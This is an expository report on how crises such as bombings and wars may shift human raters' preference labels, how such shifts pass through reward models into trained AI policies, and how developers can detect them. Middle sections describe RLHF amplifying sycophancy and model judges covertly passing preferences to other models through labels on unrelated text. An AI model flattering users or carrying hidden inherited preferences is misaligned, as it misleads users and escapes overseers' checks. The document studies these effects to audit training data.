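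September 11 is an exception. Ten years later, Americans were still somewhat more willing to give up civil liberties than in a 1997 poll, though fewer were willing than just after the attacks. Two wars and a series of new security laws kept the subject in the news for much of that decade, so it is hard to say how much of the lasting change came from the attacks themselves.

The evidence that the effects of war last has a similar weakness to Godefroidt's contrast, because it compares different wars. Bauer and colleagues found no sign that cooperation declines as the years pass, in studies carried out up to about 12 years after the fighting. But results from Nepal three years after its war and from Uganda 12 years after people's exposure can't show how Nepalis will behave nine years after they were studied.

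Gneezy and Fessler had Israeli senior citizens play the Ultimatum Game and a trust game before, during and after the 2006 war with Hezbollah. During the war, players were more willing to punish unfairness and reward cooperation, and both effects faded afterward. The study had only 50 participants, and anything else that changed in those months could have contributed. Still, the fading fits the pattern in Sierra Leone, where people who were already adults during the war showed weaker lasting effects.

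### Israeli courts after the uprising

In Israeli small claims courts, plaintiffs did better in front of a judge of their own ethnicity during the second Palestinian uprising. In 2017, Shayo and Zussman studied decisions from the same courts between 2007 and 2010, when the violence had faded, and found that in general the bias had not.

By the later period, the violence had almost stopped. In the year before the average case from 2000 to 2004, attacks had killed about 11 civilians in the area around the court, compared with close to zero for the later cases. Shayo and Zussman's online appendix covers 3,153 cases between Arabs and Jews, 1,748 from the earlier period and 1,405 from the later one, with 240 judges, 30 of them Arab. During the uprising, Arab plaintiffs were 11.5 percentage points less likely than Jewish plaintiffs to win in front of a Jewish judge and 7 points more likely to win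 in front of an Arab judge, a total gap of about 18 points. In the later period, the gap was about 15 points.

The fall from 18 to 15 is well within the margin of error, which is wide enough that the bias could have shrunk by half or grown. The data therefore give no evidence that the bias faded, but they don't rule out that it did.

The court records became available online only in late 2000, when the uprising had already begun, so there is no peacetime figure from before it. Arab and Jewish judges may have differed just as much in 1999, in which case the bias of 2007 to 2010 would be the usual level rather than a remnant of the violence. The parole board in the US state of Georgia is a better example of a lasting effect, because researchers could compare its decisions before and after September 11.

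The differences between places are more informative about the role of violence. In 2007 to 2010, the bias was still larger in areas that had suffered more attacks during the uprising. A 2014 summary of the project, *Courts after Conflict*, called this link weak, so it is less secure than the main result. Judges' personal exposure, measured by attacks near where they had worked during the uprising, did not seem to explain this pattern. Shayo and Zussman attribute the persistence of the bias to how the affected areas developed.

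If that is right, waiting for individual raters to calm down may not be enough. If a vendor in a city with many past attacks hired people who had lived elsewhere during the violence, they might still pick up the local attitudes. Replacing the staff would then change little, but moving some of the work to another city might help.

### Weeks, years and childhood

The longer a change in attitudes lasts, the more labels it affects. Suppose the railway station bombing lowers support for the answer defending trials from 73 to 67 raters in 100, which is the estimate based on survey results. The table shows average support in three invented datasets, each collected at a steady pace, if the change lasts three weeks or lasts for years.

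| When raters supplied the labels | Effect lasts three weeks | Effect lasts for years |
|---|---|---|
| The three weeks after the bombing | 67 | 67 |
| A full year, with the bombing halfway through | 72.7 | 70 |
| The following year | 73 | 67 |

A brief reaction would hardly matter in a dataset collected over a year. During the three weeks after the bombing, nobody could tell from the labels alone whether the reaction would last. The evidence on single attacks in Europe mostly points to brief reactions. A lasting change is more plausible for September 11, for places with repeated violence, and for decisions about a group that people continue to associate with the attack. A long war could produce a lasting change even if every individual reaction were brief, because new attacks would keep renewing the reaction.

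Attitudes changed by war in youth would not show up as a change in a rater's judgments over time. The Georgian children who played the sharing games in early 2009 are now between about 20 and 30 years old, a likely age for freelance rating work. If the war did leave them with a stronger preference for their own group, they would already have it when they started rating, so showing them the same comparison at different dates would not reveal it. The only sign would be a difference between them and raters who grew up in peace, which many other things about their upbringing could also explain.

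## How a shift in raters' judgments passes into a trained model

Developers combine the labels collected during a crisis with all the others, train a reward model on the mixture, and then use the reward model to train the policy. A change in raters' attitudes reaches the AI model only if it survives all three steps. Short, idealized formulas for each step let us calculate the final effect. For a typical attack, it ranges from a change nobody would notice to a large one on closely divided questions. The size of the effect depends at least as much on how the developer trains the model as on how far the raters' attitudes moved.

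### Labels as a record of the rater's state

The standard method assumes that each pair of answers has one fixed probability that people will prefer the first, and that labels are noisy samples of it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that this probability also depends on the rater's state at the time, including mood, attention and control over one's emotions. If $r_A(s)$ is the score that a rater in state $s$ would give answer A, the reward model learns from an average over all the states in which people happened to work:

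$$\bar p(A \succ B) = \text{average over } s \text{ of } \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A(s) - r_B(s))}}.$$

This makes little difference if nearly all raters work in roughly the same state, but it matters if an unusual state is common for long enough that judgments made in it form a good part of the dataset.

Strain from the work itself could shift raters' judgments. Someone who reads about abuse and self-harm all day, with little support, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional agreement and postpone practical advice. The strain could come from the prompts, or carry over from content moderation if the same people do both jobs. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis to test, outline an audit, and acknowledge that direct evidence from preference work is limited.

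The hypothesis is that distressing work gives raters a taste for comforting answers, and it doesn't address loyalty to one's own group. Applying it to parochial values extends it to a different cause, a bombing in the news, and a different result, acceptance of detention, so the psychology needs separate evidence. The arithmetic is safer to reuse because it works for any shared shift in labels, whatever produced it.

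### From raters to policy in three steps

Suppose that calm raters prefer answer B to answer A with probability $p$, that a crisis changes this probability by $\delta$, and that a fraction $f$ of the labels come from raters in the crisis. The average preference in the dataset is

$$\bar p = (1-f)\,p + f\,(p + \delta) = p + f\delta.$$

The reward model turns this average into a difference in score. Working backward through the Bradley-Terry formula, the difference is the natural logarithm of the odds, or logit: $\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The crisis labels therefore move it by

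$$\Delta r = \text{logit}(p + f\delta) - \text{logit}(p).$$

In the last stage, the ideal policy reweights answers by $e^{r/\lambda}$, as described earlier, with $\lambda$ as the strength of the penalty. If B's lead in score grows by $\Delta r$, the odds of the policy writing B rather than A change by a factor of

$$e^{\Delta r/\lambda}.$$

A weak penalty means a small $\lambda$ and a large factor.

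In surveys, for example, the average Islamist attack in a Western democracy had an effect of 0.16 (Cohen's d). If a rater's leaning toward B varies along a bell curve from one judgment to the next, and the rater chooses B whenever it is above zero, then an undecided rater's curve centers on zero and $p$ is 50 percent. If the crisis shifts the curve up by 0.16 standard deviations, about 56 percent of it lies above zero, so $\delta$ is a little over 6 percentage points.

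If a quarter of the labels come from such raters, the average preference for B is 51.6 percent, and $\Delta r$ is about 0.064. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the factor is $e^{0.64}$, or about 1.9. A policy that would have written A and B equally often after training on calm labels now writes B about 65 percent of the time, a shift of 15 percentage points caused by a change of less than 2 points in the raters' average preference.

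Each row of the table below changes one input and leaves the others alone.

| Version of the example | Final odds of B against A | Share of answers that are B |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.9 to 1 | 65% |
| Half the survey effect carries over to rating ($d = 0.08$) | 1.4 to 1 | 58% |
| Three weeks of a year's labels are from the crisis | 1.2 to 1 | 54% |
| All the labels are from the crisis | 13 to 1 | 93% |
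| Stronger penalty ($\lambda = 1$) | 1.07 to 1 | 52% |
| The starting model writes B only 1% of the time | 1.9 to 99 | 1.9% |

### Where the example exaggerates

The most important assumption is the value of $\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is 1 and the starting model is evenly balanced, the ideal policy writes the two answers in the same proportion as raters chose them, 51.6 to 48.4. Any further imbalance comes from training, which magnifies any preference, including those that people express in calm times. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give no measured value for $\lambda$, and 0.1 is only an illustration. The value also has to be interpreted alongside the scale of the scores, since multiplying both by ten would leave the policy unchanged.

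The example also assumes that raters are evenly split. Strong training makes a small shift matter a great deal when raters are almost evenly divided, but hardly at all when they have a clear favorite. In the railway station example, 73 of 100 calm raters preferred the answer defending trials. If a quarter of the labels shifted by the same 0.16, that number would fall to about 71.6, and the score would change by about 0.07, much like before. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the ideal policy would favor that answer by about 21,000 to 1 on calm labels and about 10,500 to 1 on the shifted ones, so a user would almost never see the other answer in either case.

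Those enormous odds are also a reason to distrust the last formula. It describes a policy that has reached the exact optimum, and developers stop training well short of that. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that the real change would depend on the model's capacity, the training procedure and how scores vary across all the answers the model could write, not just two.

Several other assumptions probably inflate the result. The survey effect may not carry over fully to rating, and fear and anger could push raters in different directions. The example also assumes that the reward model reproduces the average preference for this pair exactly, but a real one must fit thousands of pairs at once and will miss some.

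Two assumptions could make the result too small. One is the shift of 0.16, since raters close to an attack may shift by much more. The other is the value of $f$, which is the share of crisis labels among prompts of the relevant kind and can be higher than their share of the whole dataset. If users ask half of a year's questions about detention in the three weeks after a bombing, and raters judge them immediately, $f$ for detention questions is 50 percent, even though three weeks is about 6 percent of a year.

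### Why more data does not remove a shared shift

Developers often rely on large numbers of labels to cancel out individual quirks, and for independent errors that works. With 100 labels on a closely divided question, chance alone typically moves the result by about 5 percentage points in either direction. With 10,000, it moves it by about half a point. A shared shift of 1.6 points is invisible in the smaller dataset and clear in the larger one. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would only make the reward model fit the shifted average more precisely. (Raters do not have to influence each other for this to happen. If their errors are correlated as well, the average becomes less precise, but its expected shift stays the same.)

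Careless rating moves support for an answer closer to 50 percent but not past it, so the answer most raters prefer stays the same, whereas a crisis can push support past 50 percent. If a fifth of raters chose at random, for example, support for the answer defending trials would fall from 73 to about 68 percent.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a label but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples include the rater's identity and the date, since people's preferences may depend on the day of the week or the month. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, the reward model still ranks answers by their average value to people if the disturbance from hidden context is independent and follows the same distribution for every answer. A crisis breaks this assumption about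 the disturbance because it raises the appeal of one kind of answer and lowers that of another.

### A reward model as a vote count

When the condition fails, the reward model ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is its average probability of winning a comparison with each of the other answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard training puts answers in exactly this order if the data are unlimited, the model can represent any set of scores, and raters compare all pairs equally often.

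With two answers, the Borda count picks the one most raters prefer. With three, a minority of crisis labels can change the winner. For example, the detention prompt might have three answers: one defends trials, one accepts detention with a weekly review by a judge, and one accepts detention for as long as the danger lasts. Calm raters prefer them in that order. After the attack, raters put weekly review first, open-ended detention second and trials last. In this example, 60 percent of the labels come from calm raters and 40 percent from the crisis.

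The answer defending trials then wins 60 percent of its comparisons with each of the other two, for a Borda count of 0.6. Weekly review wins only 40 percent of its comparisons with trials but all of its comparisons with open-ended detention, for a count of 0.7. The reward model therefore scores weekly review highest, although 60 percent of raters who compared it directly with trials preferred trials. With these rankings, weekly review overtakes trials once crisis labels exceed one-third of the total. Without the open-ended detention answer, crisis labels would have needed a majority.

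The vote also doesn't measure how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for college applicants whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most users find information about grants for poorer students slightly annoying, so training teaches the assistant to leave it out, which greatly harms the few who need it. In a crisis, it is reassuring that a terrified rater's label gets no more weight than a calm rater's. But if most raters come to mildly favor profiling airline passengers, the labels of the few whom guards would pull aside at every airport also get no extra weight.

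They also show this blending in real labels. In a well-known dataset from Anthropic, some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The researchers tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful reply higher 52 percent of the time, one trained only on the harmlessness labels 4 percent, and one trained on both 25 percent. The combined model's training data didn't include which standard each rater had used. A reward model could blend two standards in the same way if half its labels came from before an attack and half from after it. However, the helpfulness and harmlessness standards came from deliberate instructions and differed far more than opinion before and after an attack is likely to.

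The mixing gets worse when people rate answers to questions they wrote themselves, as ChatGPT users do when they choose between two replies. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of doctors, who ask more technical questions than other people and also like more technical answers. A reward model trained without information about who is asking can't separate the effect of the question from the effect of the person. After a bombing, frightened people would ask most of the questions about suspects and judge the answers themselves. The dataset might contain very few judgments of those answers by calm people, so there would be little to offset the frightened judgments when the reward model is trained.

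### What corrupted labels do to a reward model

No experiment has trained a model on labels from a real crisis. In a related experiment in *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random fraction of 160,800 comparisons, then trained reward models of two sizes. In the smaller model, the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved when about 16 percent of the labels were swapped. In the larger one, it halved at about 33 percent. Accuracy, the usual measure of quality, is how often the reward model agrees with raters on new pairs. It barely changed, falling by less than one percentage point in the smaller model when 10 percent of the labels were swapped.

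Randomly swapping labels tests the effect of careless raters, not of a shift that raters share. As more labels were swapped, the reward models became less confident but did not become confident in the opposite preferences. This apparent robustness is not evidence that a reward model would resist a crisis effect.

Another part of the experiment is closer to what a crisis might do to ratings. Wu swapped 30 percent of the labels, choosing either the pairs with the largest difference in score or those with the smallest. Swapping the clear cases left most of the signal intact, but swapping the close calls nearly destroyed it. A modest change of opinion would also mostly flip close calls, because a shift of 0.16 standard deviations wouldn't reverse a strong preference.

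Even so, the crisis in the worked example changes a much smaller share of labels than these experiments did. It changes at most 6 in 100 judgments by affected raters, or fewer than 2 in 100 of all labels on the relevant prompts. Wu's lowest rate was 10 in 100 across the entire dataset, and the test on close calls reversed every label it targeted. The plausible harm from a typical attack is a small tilt on a few subjects, in a reward model that otherwise works well.

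Wu also tested how firmly people hold the preferences they record. Fifty volunteers compared AI answers, and on some trials the next page showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They failed to notice 91 percent of these swaps, and many explained why the rejected answer was better. Many labels in ordinary datasets are apparently close calls like these, which increases the number that a crisis could change. The result also weakens the case for written justifications as a safeguard, since people can give sensible reasons for a choice they never made.

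### How training amplifies a tilt toward agreement

The best-studied bias in preference data is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with what the user seems to believe even when it is false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze how it gets from raters into a policy, and their mathematics applies to any behavior that an answer either shows or doesn't. Let $q$ be the probability that the starting model shows the behavior on a given prompt, and $g$ the average lead in score of answers that show it over answers that don't. For gentle training, the change in $q$ is approximately

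$$\frac{q\,(1-q)\,g}{\lambda}.$$

The sign of $g$ sets the direction of the change. The size of the change also depends on $q(1-q)$, which is largest when the starting model is equally likely to give either kind of answer and close to zero when it almost always gives the same kind. If a model already defends trials in 99 answers out of 100, a small tilt in the labels barely changes its behavior, as the last row of the table above illustrates. Stronger training makes even the direction harder to predict, because a few answers with very high scores can outweigh the average.

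Shapira and colleagues then looked for such leads in public reward models. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake for each, and scored them all. On 30 to 40 percent of prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. The researchers next had a language model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As they increased the number of replies, the selected reply agreed with the user more often on the prompts where agreement had scored higher on average, and less often on the others. The difference in average scores therefore predicted whether selection would increase or decrease agreement. The researchers did not trace this difference back to particular raters, and they used selection among several replies as a stand-in for full training.

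Sycophancy could also distort a model's answers in a crisis without any change in raters' values. After a bombing, more users will write prompts that already contain an opinion, such as "Why are they even giving these men a trial?" A model that tends to agree with its users would give harsher answers because its users are harsher. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the tilt toward agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because people like to see their own beliefs confirmed. If so, feedback from ordinary users would be more vulnerable in a crisis than labels from paid raters who judge other people's prompts, though nobody has tested this.

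### Reasons to expect a small effect

If raters react like survey respondents, an attack should leave labels on most prompts unchanged. Even on political prompts, the two answers often take the same position. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) found this in two popular preference datasets, where the preferred and rejected answers differed mainly in style, such as length or tone. If both answers defend giving suspects a trial, a rater who has become harsher toward suspects can't show that by choosing between them.

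Bhatia and colleagues also tracked when models acquire their positions. They trained open models from the Llama and Qwen families and, at many points along the way, asked them 550 questions on 11 contested subjects. GPT-4o classified each reply as supporting, neutral or opposing. The largest changes came in the first training stage, when models imitate example answers. On immigration, one model's probability of a neutral reply rose by 0.38 within the first tenth of that stage. Later training on the two preference datasets changed much less. (The researchers call these later changes minimal, which is a little generous: one training method raised the probability of a supportive reply by 0.18 on immigration and 0.27 on climate change.)

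To test whether preference training can change a model's positions, researchers built a dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one answer for and one against a position. In each training run, they always labeled the same side as preferred. Such labels are far more one-sided than any a crisis would produce. With PPO, a standard algorithm for training with a separate reward model, one model's probability of supporting immigration moved by 0.02 or less, whichever side the labels favored. With direct preference optimization, it rose by 0.53 when the labels favored support.

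The PPO result is strong evidence against taking the worked example literally. When every label favors one side, the ideal formula predicts an overwhelming change, but the real policy hardly moved. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and they found larger changes when they weakened it. A crisis effect of the same size might therefore disappear at one company and appear at another that trains differently. All their models had at most 8 billion parameters, so the balance between training stages could differ in the largest commercial models. But they cite a 2026 post by Engels and colleagues that reports a similar pattern in the safety behavior of Google's Gemini.

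Later training can also weaken or hide an earlier shift. Companies usually train on preferences in several rounds, often with different raters, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that later rounds may dilute or override what a model learned earlier. Instructions that a company adds to the finished model can hide any shift that remains. But a later round can correct a shift only if it includes relevant prompts. A year of labels on computer programs, for example, would not obviously teach a model to defend trials again.

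Written principles and model judges offer another kind of protection. News events don't affect a model that compares answers according to a fixed document, so it would label the same pair the same way the day before a bombing and the day after. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for such methods, because these avoid taking on raters' biases directly. This may be the best protection available in a brief crisis, provided nobody rewrites the document during it.

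### How a model judge can preserve an old shift

An AI judge that does not react to this year's crisis may still carry the effects of an earlier one. If its training data included labels collected during a war, it may interpret a phrase like "reasonable security measures" the way frightened people did at the time. It will then apply that interpretation to every pair it compares, long after the raters have calmed down. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk warn that a bias could pass from one model to another in this way without any human rater, and that its origin would become harder to trace.

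The shift could grow from one model to the next. Suppose the policy from the worked example becomes the next judge and picks B as often as it writes B, 65 percent of the time. The next reward model would then give B a lead of about 0.64, ten times the original one. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the ideal policy would favor B by almost 600 to 1. At $\lambda = 1$ the original lead of 0.064 would pass on unchanged. Real training can fall far short of the ideal, so the 600-to-1 figure is a theoretical worst case, not a forecast. Still, a company can't assume that a small bias will fade by itself over successive models.

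A shift can also pass from one model to another through example answers, and the evidence for this route is better. One of the datasets that Bhatia and colleagues used for the first training stage consists of real conversations with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model that tended to give neutral replies on contested subjects. Models trained on those conversations also became more neutral, although nobody had set out to make them so. An older model's harsher view of suspects could presumably spread in the same way.

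A series of experiments suggests that judges can also pass on preferences through labels on unrelated text. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had one copy of a small language model write lists of numbers. They instructed a second copy, the judge, to love a particular animal, such as cats, and used its probabilities to label some lists as preferred and others as rejected. Training on these labels made the first copy more likely to name that animal as its favorite, while training on reversed labels made it less likely to do so. In some cases, a second round of judging and training strengthened the effect.

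That experiment isolated the judge's preference by comparing its probabilities with those of a neutral judge, which real training wouldn't do. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) removed this advantage by using the judge's full score as the reward. They tested 48 combinations of model, animal pair, type of text and way of giving the judge its preference, and confirmed transfer in 17. The effects were small, typically changing the relative likelihood of two animals' names by about 7 percent. They detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family. They also tested judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers, and some of these traits appeared in the trained model's replies.

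*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports evidence against relying on a judge from another company to solve this problem. A small model selected comparisons from an existing preference dataset, favoring those whose labels best matched a hidden instruction. Training on these comparisons strengthened the intended trait in the small model and in four unrelated models. The two findings are compatible because lists of numbers contain little besides statistical patterns specific to one model, while ordinary text may contain patterns that any model can learn.

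Researchers deliberately gave all of these judges a strong preference. A judge trained partly on labels collected during a crisis would have a much weaker preference, and would probably pass it on more through openly favoring harsher answers about suspects than through hidden patterns in unrelated text. Those hidden patterns matter mainly for a developer who hopes to solve the problem by removing political prompts from what the judge evaluates.

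Model judges are also easy to sway. Wu asked 15 language models to choose between two answers, then told them that the answer they had rejected was much better and asked them to reconsider. Among the 13 models tested correctly, the median model switched its choice 91 percent of the time. During a crisis, a worried manager could easily sway such a judge by adding a sentence to its instructions.

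## How to detect a crisis effect in preference data

If raters react like survey respondents, a typical attack would move labels on a few subjects by a few percentage points. A developer can look for this effect by checking whether labels shift in one direction among raters near the crisis but not among raters elsewhere. Checking whether raters contradict themselves won't reveal it, because moral judgments can vary by more than a few percentage points from one week to the next even without a crisis.

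### How much moral choices vary in ordinary times

In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including the number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add, and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 choices. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, and the researchers shuffled the order of the facts and the patients' positions on the screen so that people wouldn't recognize the repeats. The results cover 404 people who completed at least three sessions within two weeks.

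People changed their answer about 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair of patients. They changed it least often when seven of the eight facts favored the same patient, and more often when the facts were evenly balanced. These changes happened without a crisis, so a rater who switches sides on a hard question after a bombing might have switched anyway.

Some of the variation was systematic. Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session, and the models from two sessions agreed slightly less the more time had passed between them. Many people came to rely more on whichever fact mattered most to them. They may have been getting tired or working out what they thought, and the researchers point out that choices alone can't show which.

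Random switching largely cancels out in the average when opinion is evenly divided. Suppose 1,000 raters, evenly split, judge the same pair of answers in May and again in June. In an ordinary year, 100 switch to the stricter answer and 100 switch away from it, so its share of the vote stays the same. If a bombing happens between the two dates, perhaps 130 switch to the stricter answer and 70 switch away, which raises its share by 6 points. The total number of switches is 200 in both cases, so a quality check that only counted switches would not detect the change.

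Common ways of cleaning the data can also create or hide a shift. Ghafouri and colleagues studied a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6 percent of cases. The more consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points higher on average, so removing inconsistent raters also made the data stricter. Part of this link may come from the scale itself, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Demographic, political and psychological traits hardly predicted who would be inconsistent, so a vendor could not simply use them to screen out such people when hiring.

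If a vendor began to filter out inconsistent raters in the month of an attack, the labels on harmful prompts could become stricter without anyone changing their mind. A filter could also hide a real crisis effect, because raters whose views changed because of the attack will contradict their own earlier labels and might be removed. It's safer to look for a crisis effect in the labels before any cleaning.

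### Anchor items and the records that go with them

Developers can rule out some explanations by keeping part of the rating work fixed. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists drift in raters' labels as a common source of error and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits. In NAEP, the US national school assessment, current scorers mark a pool of answers that earlier scorers have already marked, and any difference between the two sets of scores suggests that standards have changed. Developers can make the same check on ratings of AI answers by using anchor items, in which raters see a fixed prompt with the same two answers at different dates, mixed in with their ordinary work.

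The choice of anchor items affects the result, as Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022) found for the rescoring of old test papers in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*. If nearly everyone already prefers the same answer, even a real change in attitudes will flip few labels, so the anchor set needs some closely divided comparisons. But if a developer picks items because they looked closely divided in one small batch, that split was partly luck. Later labels will tend to move away from it, and the developer may mistake this for a change in attitudes. Collecting a fresh baseline after choosing the items avoids this problem.

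Some anchor items should cover subjects that a crisis is unlikely to affect, such as recipes or computer programs. If labels on recipes shift as much as labels on detention without trial, a new rating interface is a more likely cause than fear. Other items can come in two versions, one about a foreign suspect and one about a fellow citizen, to test for parochialism.

Raters may remember an anchor item and repeat their old answer, which would hide a real change. Leaving several weeks between showings and rotating items from a larger pool makes this less likely. Rewording the prompt is a poor solution because the new wording may itself change the score. One person in the data that Ghafouri and colleagues studied gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

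Every label also needs a date, the rater's region, a stable code for the rater, and the version of the guidelines in force. Most of this is easy to record. But location data could endanger raters in a war zone if it leaked, so a broad region is better than an address.

Following the same raters over time helps distinguish a change in their preferences from a change in who is working. Most studies of attacks that interrupted a survey compare different people before and after the attack. *The Longitudinal Unexpected Event during Survey Design* (Bargsted, 2025) explores how to combine that method with repeated interviews of the same people.

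Keeping participants across repeated sessions is hard, though. Of the 1,227 participants in the kidney study who passed its attention checks, only 404 completed three sessions and 132 completed all five, even without a war to disrupt the study. Near a war, the raters who drop out may be the ones it has affected most, so the data from those who remain would underestimate the change.

### Comparing raters near the crisis with raters elsewhere

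Suppose a developer has anchor items about detention and two groups of raters, one in the country where the attack happened and one far away. The table gives the percentage of raters who prefer the stricter answer.

| Raters | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the affected country | 50 | 58 | +8 |
| Elsewhere | 50 | 52 | +2 |

The raters elsewhere show what probably would have happened without the attack. Something moved them by 2 points, perhaps a clearer set of instructions, and the same thing presumably moved the affected raters too. Subtracting it gives the estimated crisis effect:

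$$(58 - 50) - (52 - 50) = 6 \text{ percentage points}.$$

Statisticians call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that the two groups' opinions would have changed by the same amount without the attack, even if they differed beforehand. That assumption is more believable if the groups' opinions moved together in the months before, which is a good reason to start collecting anchor labels well before any crisis.

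Percentage points are a poor measure if the groups start far apart, because a group that already prefers the stricter answer 95 percent of the time can't rise by 8 points. Log-odds, the units the Bradley-Terry model uses for differences in score, avoid that ceiling. In this example, the crisis effect is about 0.24 in log-odds.

The distant raters may also have reacted to the attack, as American immigration judges did to the Madrid train bombings. If their entire 2-point change was a reaction to the news, the true effect on the nearby raters was 8 points, and subtracting the distant raters' change removed a quarter of it. When the whole world follows an attack, every group of raters may be affected to some degree. The estimate then measures only how much more the nearby raters changed than the distant ones.

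### What could mislead the comparison

This comparison can go wrong for the same two reasons as studies of attacks that interrupt a survey. Something other than the crisis may have changed the answers, or different kinds of people may have answered before and after it. *Unexpected Event during Survey Design* (Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández, 2020) is the standard guide to these problems.

The 2016 attack in Nice, for example, took place on Bastille Day, so a change in French opinion afterward could reflect either the attack or the national holiday. Opinion may also have been drifting already, in which case almost any date would appear to mark a change. Reactions to the attack, such as speeches, news coverage and new laws, make it hard to isolate the effect of the violence. A developer may not need to isolate it, because the labels are just as skewed whether a bomb or a politician's speech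 about it frightened the raters.

The effect of a war is harder to measure than that of a sudden attack because people often see a war coming. If troops have been gathering at a border for two months, raters may have changed their judgments before the fighting starts. Labels from the weeks before the war would then be a poor baseline, and comparing later labels with them would understate the effect.

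Early and late respondents can also be different kinds of people. In 18 of the 21 countries in the 2014 European Social Survey, people who took more attempts to reach were interviewed later. Those who answered early tended to be older, less educated and out of work. *Nonrandom Timing, Biased Inference?* raises a related problem with geography. If interviewers move from one region to the next and an event happens partway through, the interviews before and after it come from different places. The same problem arises in preference data when a vendor finishes a batch in Manila before starting one in Nairobi.

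Muñoz and colleagues illustrate these problems with the attack on *Charlie Hebdo*, which happened during a four-month French survey. People who answered after the attack were younger, more educated, harder to reach and less likely to have voted for the governing party. Keeping only interviews within 20 days of the attack removed most of those differences, but it also cut the sample from 1,867 people to 310. Satisfaction with the government was higher after the attack in both samples, by 0.88 points on a 0-to-10 scale in the simple comparison and by 1.07 points in the smaller sample after further corrections for who was in it.

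This problem also arises in rating work because many raters choose their hours. After a bombing, some raters log off for a week and others work more because they need the money. Developers can compare the two groups' ages, regions and earlier labels. They should not adjust for anything the bombing may have changed, such as how worried a rater feels or which party the rater now supports, because that could remove part of the effect they are looking for.

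Several of the checks in the guide would take little work to run on preference labels. A developer can test a false date, on which nothing happened, such as the midpoint of the period before the attack or the date of the attack a year earlier. If the false date produces a shift of 5 points, a shift of 6 at the real date is not much evidence that the attack had an effect. Published research often skips these checks. Of 44 studies that Muñoz and colleagues reviewed, 75 percent compared the makeup of the groups surveyed before and after the event, but only 14 percent tried false dates in the period before the event and 18 percent examined who had failed to respond. This makes the evidence on how attacks change opinion less secure.

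### How many labels it takes

On an evenly divided question, the average shift found in surveys would raise support for the stricter answer from 50 to 56.4 percent (56.36 before rounding). Suppose the developer wants an 80 percent chance of detecting such a rise, and accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two percentages, written as fractions, the number of independent labels needed in each period is about

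$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,\right]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}.$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent risk and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance. The answer is about 960 labels from before the attack and 960 from after it. Because the difference is squared, an effect half as large would require about four times as many labels.

Difference-in-differences needs more labels because it combines four averages, each with its own chance error. Detecting the same shift takes about 1,900 labels in each of the four groups, or roughly 7,700 in all. If the developer in the table above had only 1,000 labels per group, the plausible range around the 6-point estimate would be about 0 to 12 points.

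All these figures assume that the labels are independent, but raters who share an office, a supervisor and a local news channel tend to give similar answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard correction called the design effect. If raters work in clusters of size $m$, each rater gives one label, and the correlation between raters in the same cluster is $\rho$, the required number grows by a factor of

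$$D = 1 + (m - 1)\rho.$$

With clusters of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 20.9, so each period needs about 20,000 labels instead of 960. If each rater gave only one label, each period would need about three times as many raters as all of HelpSteer3-Preference.

Nobody has measured this correlation among people who rate AI answers, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer 0.1 only as an illustration. With a correlation of 0.01, the factor would be about 3 and the total about 2,900. A developer whose records show which office each label came from should use them to estimate the correlation before deciding how many labels to buy.

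Hiring more people in the same offices is a poor way to reach the target. At a correlation of 0.1, a cluster of any size provides no more information than 10 independent raters. With 200 raters per cluster, reaching the target takes 20,000 raters in 100 clusters. With 10 per cluster, the design effect falls to 1.9, and about 1,800 raters in about 180 clusters would reach the same target.

Asking the same raters twice also requires fewer labels, because lasting differences between people or offices cancel out. If 20 percent of raters switch their answers between the two showings, as in the example with 1,000 raters, about 380 people answering twice would be enough to detect the 6.4-point shift. This assumes that raters change their answers independently. A crisis that affects some offices more than others would violate that assumption and raise the required number again.

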